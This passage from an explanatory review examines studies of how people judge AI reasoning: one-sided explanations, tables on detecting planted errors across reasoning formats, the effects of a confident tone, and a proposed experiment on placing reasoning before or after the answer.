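In the experiment, 50% of the assistant's answers were correct. If 90% were correct and people accepted answers at the same rates, about 71% of their judgments would be correct with the one-sided explanation and 66% with arguments on both sides. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. Persuasion can therefore improve people's average accuracy when an assistant is reliable, but it is harmful when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

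Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found the same pattern. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. Users can check an answer against a source, but an explanation may only repeat the model's mistake in more detail.

### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

Users may benefit more from reasoning when they can follow the steps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people questions in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. GPT-5 had answered each question in six formats, and the researchers planted one error in some of the replies. Participants had to say which step, if any, contained the error:

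| Format | Favorite format | Correct reasoning flagged as wrong | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several attempts with a majority answer | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

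People located errors most reliably in plain step-by-step reasoning, but slightly more of them preferred a plan followed by its execution. The gap in locating errors between these two formats is large (95.5% compared with 57.1%). The gaps in false alarms are much weaker evidence because each participant judged each format only once in this task, so rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to about two people and five people.

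The formats also differed in wording, length and detail, and the errors may have been easier to spot in some than in others. The direct-answer format had no worked-out reasoning, so its results don't show how people would do with an explanation placed after the answer.

Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one reply each about whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one kind of flaw. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

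| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

These rates may overstate how often people notice errors in everyday use, because the researchers asked about errors directly. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in the reasoning of the six models they examined.

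A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but had no clear effect on agreement or trust. It multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61, which would lower a 50% reporting rate to 38%. This could matter for summaries of the reasoning, which may remove expressions of doubt, as GPT-4o-mini did with the integral. Park and colleagues didn't test summaries. A good summary could also make an error easier to find by leaving out irrelevant text.

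Trust increased with agreement (a correlation of 0.82), and people who trusted the system more reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people examine a verdict's reasoning less when they agree with it. The effect could also run the other way, since noticing an error is a good reason to trust the system less.

### What people report and what they do

People can feel that they understand an answer without being better at judging it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants said in 83.0% of cases that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. Yet R1 had written the full reasoning before it answered, while V3 had written the explanation without access to that reasoning.

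When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Confusing reasoning may have served as a warning, since most of the answers that came with it were wrong.

Lower trust doesn't necessarily make people rely on an assistant less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model with this interface than with an ordinary one (p = 0.015), but they didn't rely on the model's answers significantly less (p = 0.313). With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

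Ratings alone are therefore a poor test of whether displayed reasoning helps, but researchers often use them. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reviewed 258 papers about language models from CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. They found that researchers who evaluated a model's reasoning often judged it by how useful it seemed to users.

### The missing test of position

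None of these studies varies only the position of the reasoning. Palod and colleagues come closest. They put the reasoning and the summary before the answer and the explanations after it, but these texts also differ in content, length and the model that wrote them. It is therefore unknown whether people trust an answer more when the same reasoning appears before or after it.

People who see the answer first may read the explanation mainly as confirmation, but if the reasoning comes first, it may convince them before they reach the answer.

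A direct test would show everyone the same reasoning and answer, with the reasoning first half the time and the answer first the other half. It would need both right and wrong answers, and it would have to reveal the two parts one at a time so that people couldn't skip to the answer. The reasoning could not state the answer, or people shown the reasoning first would see the answer too early. The total wait should be the same in both orders, since delay by itself can change how people rate a reply.

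Such a test would need many more people than the one by Palod and colleagues, who recruited 25 per group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference in how often people accept wrong answers, researchers would need about 800 judgments of wrong answers in each group, which means at least 200 people per group if each person judges four.
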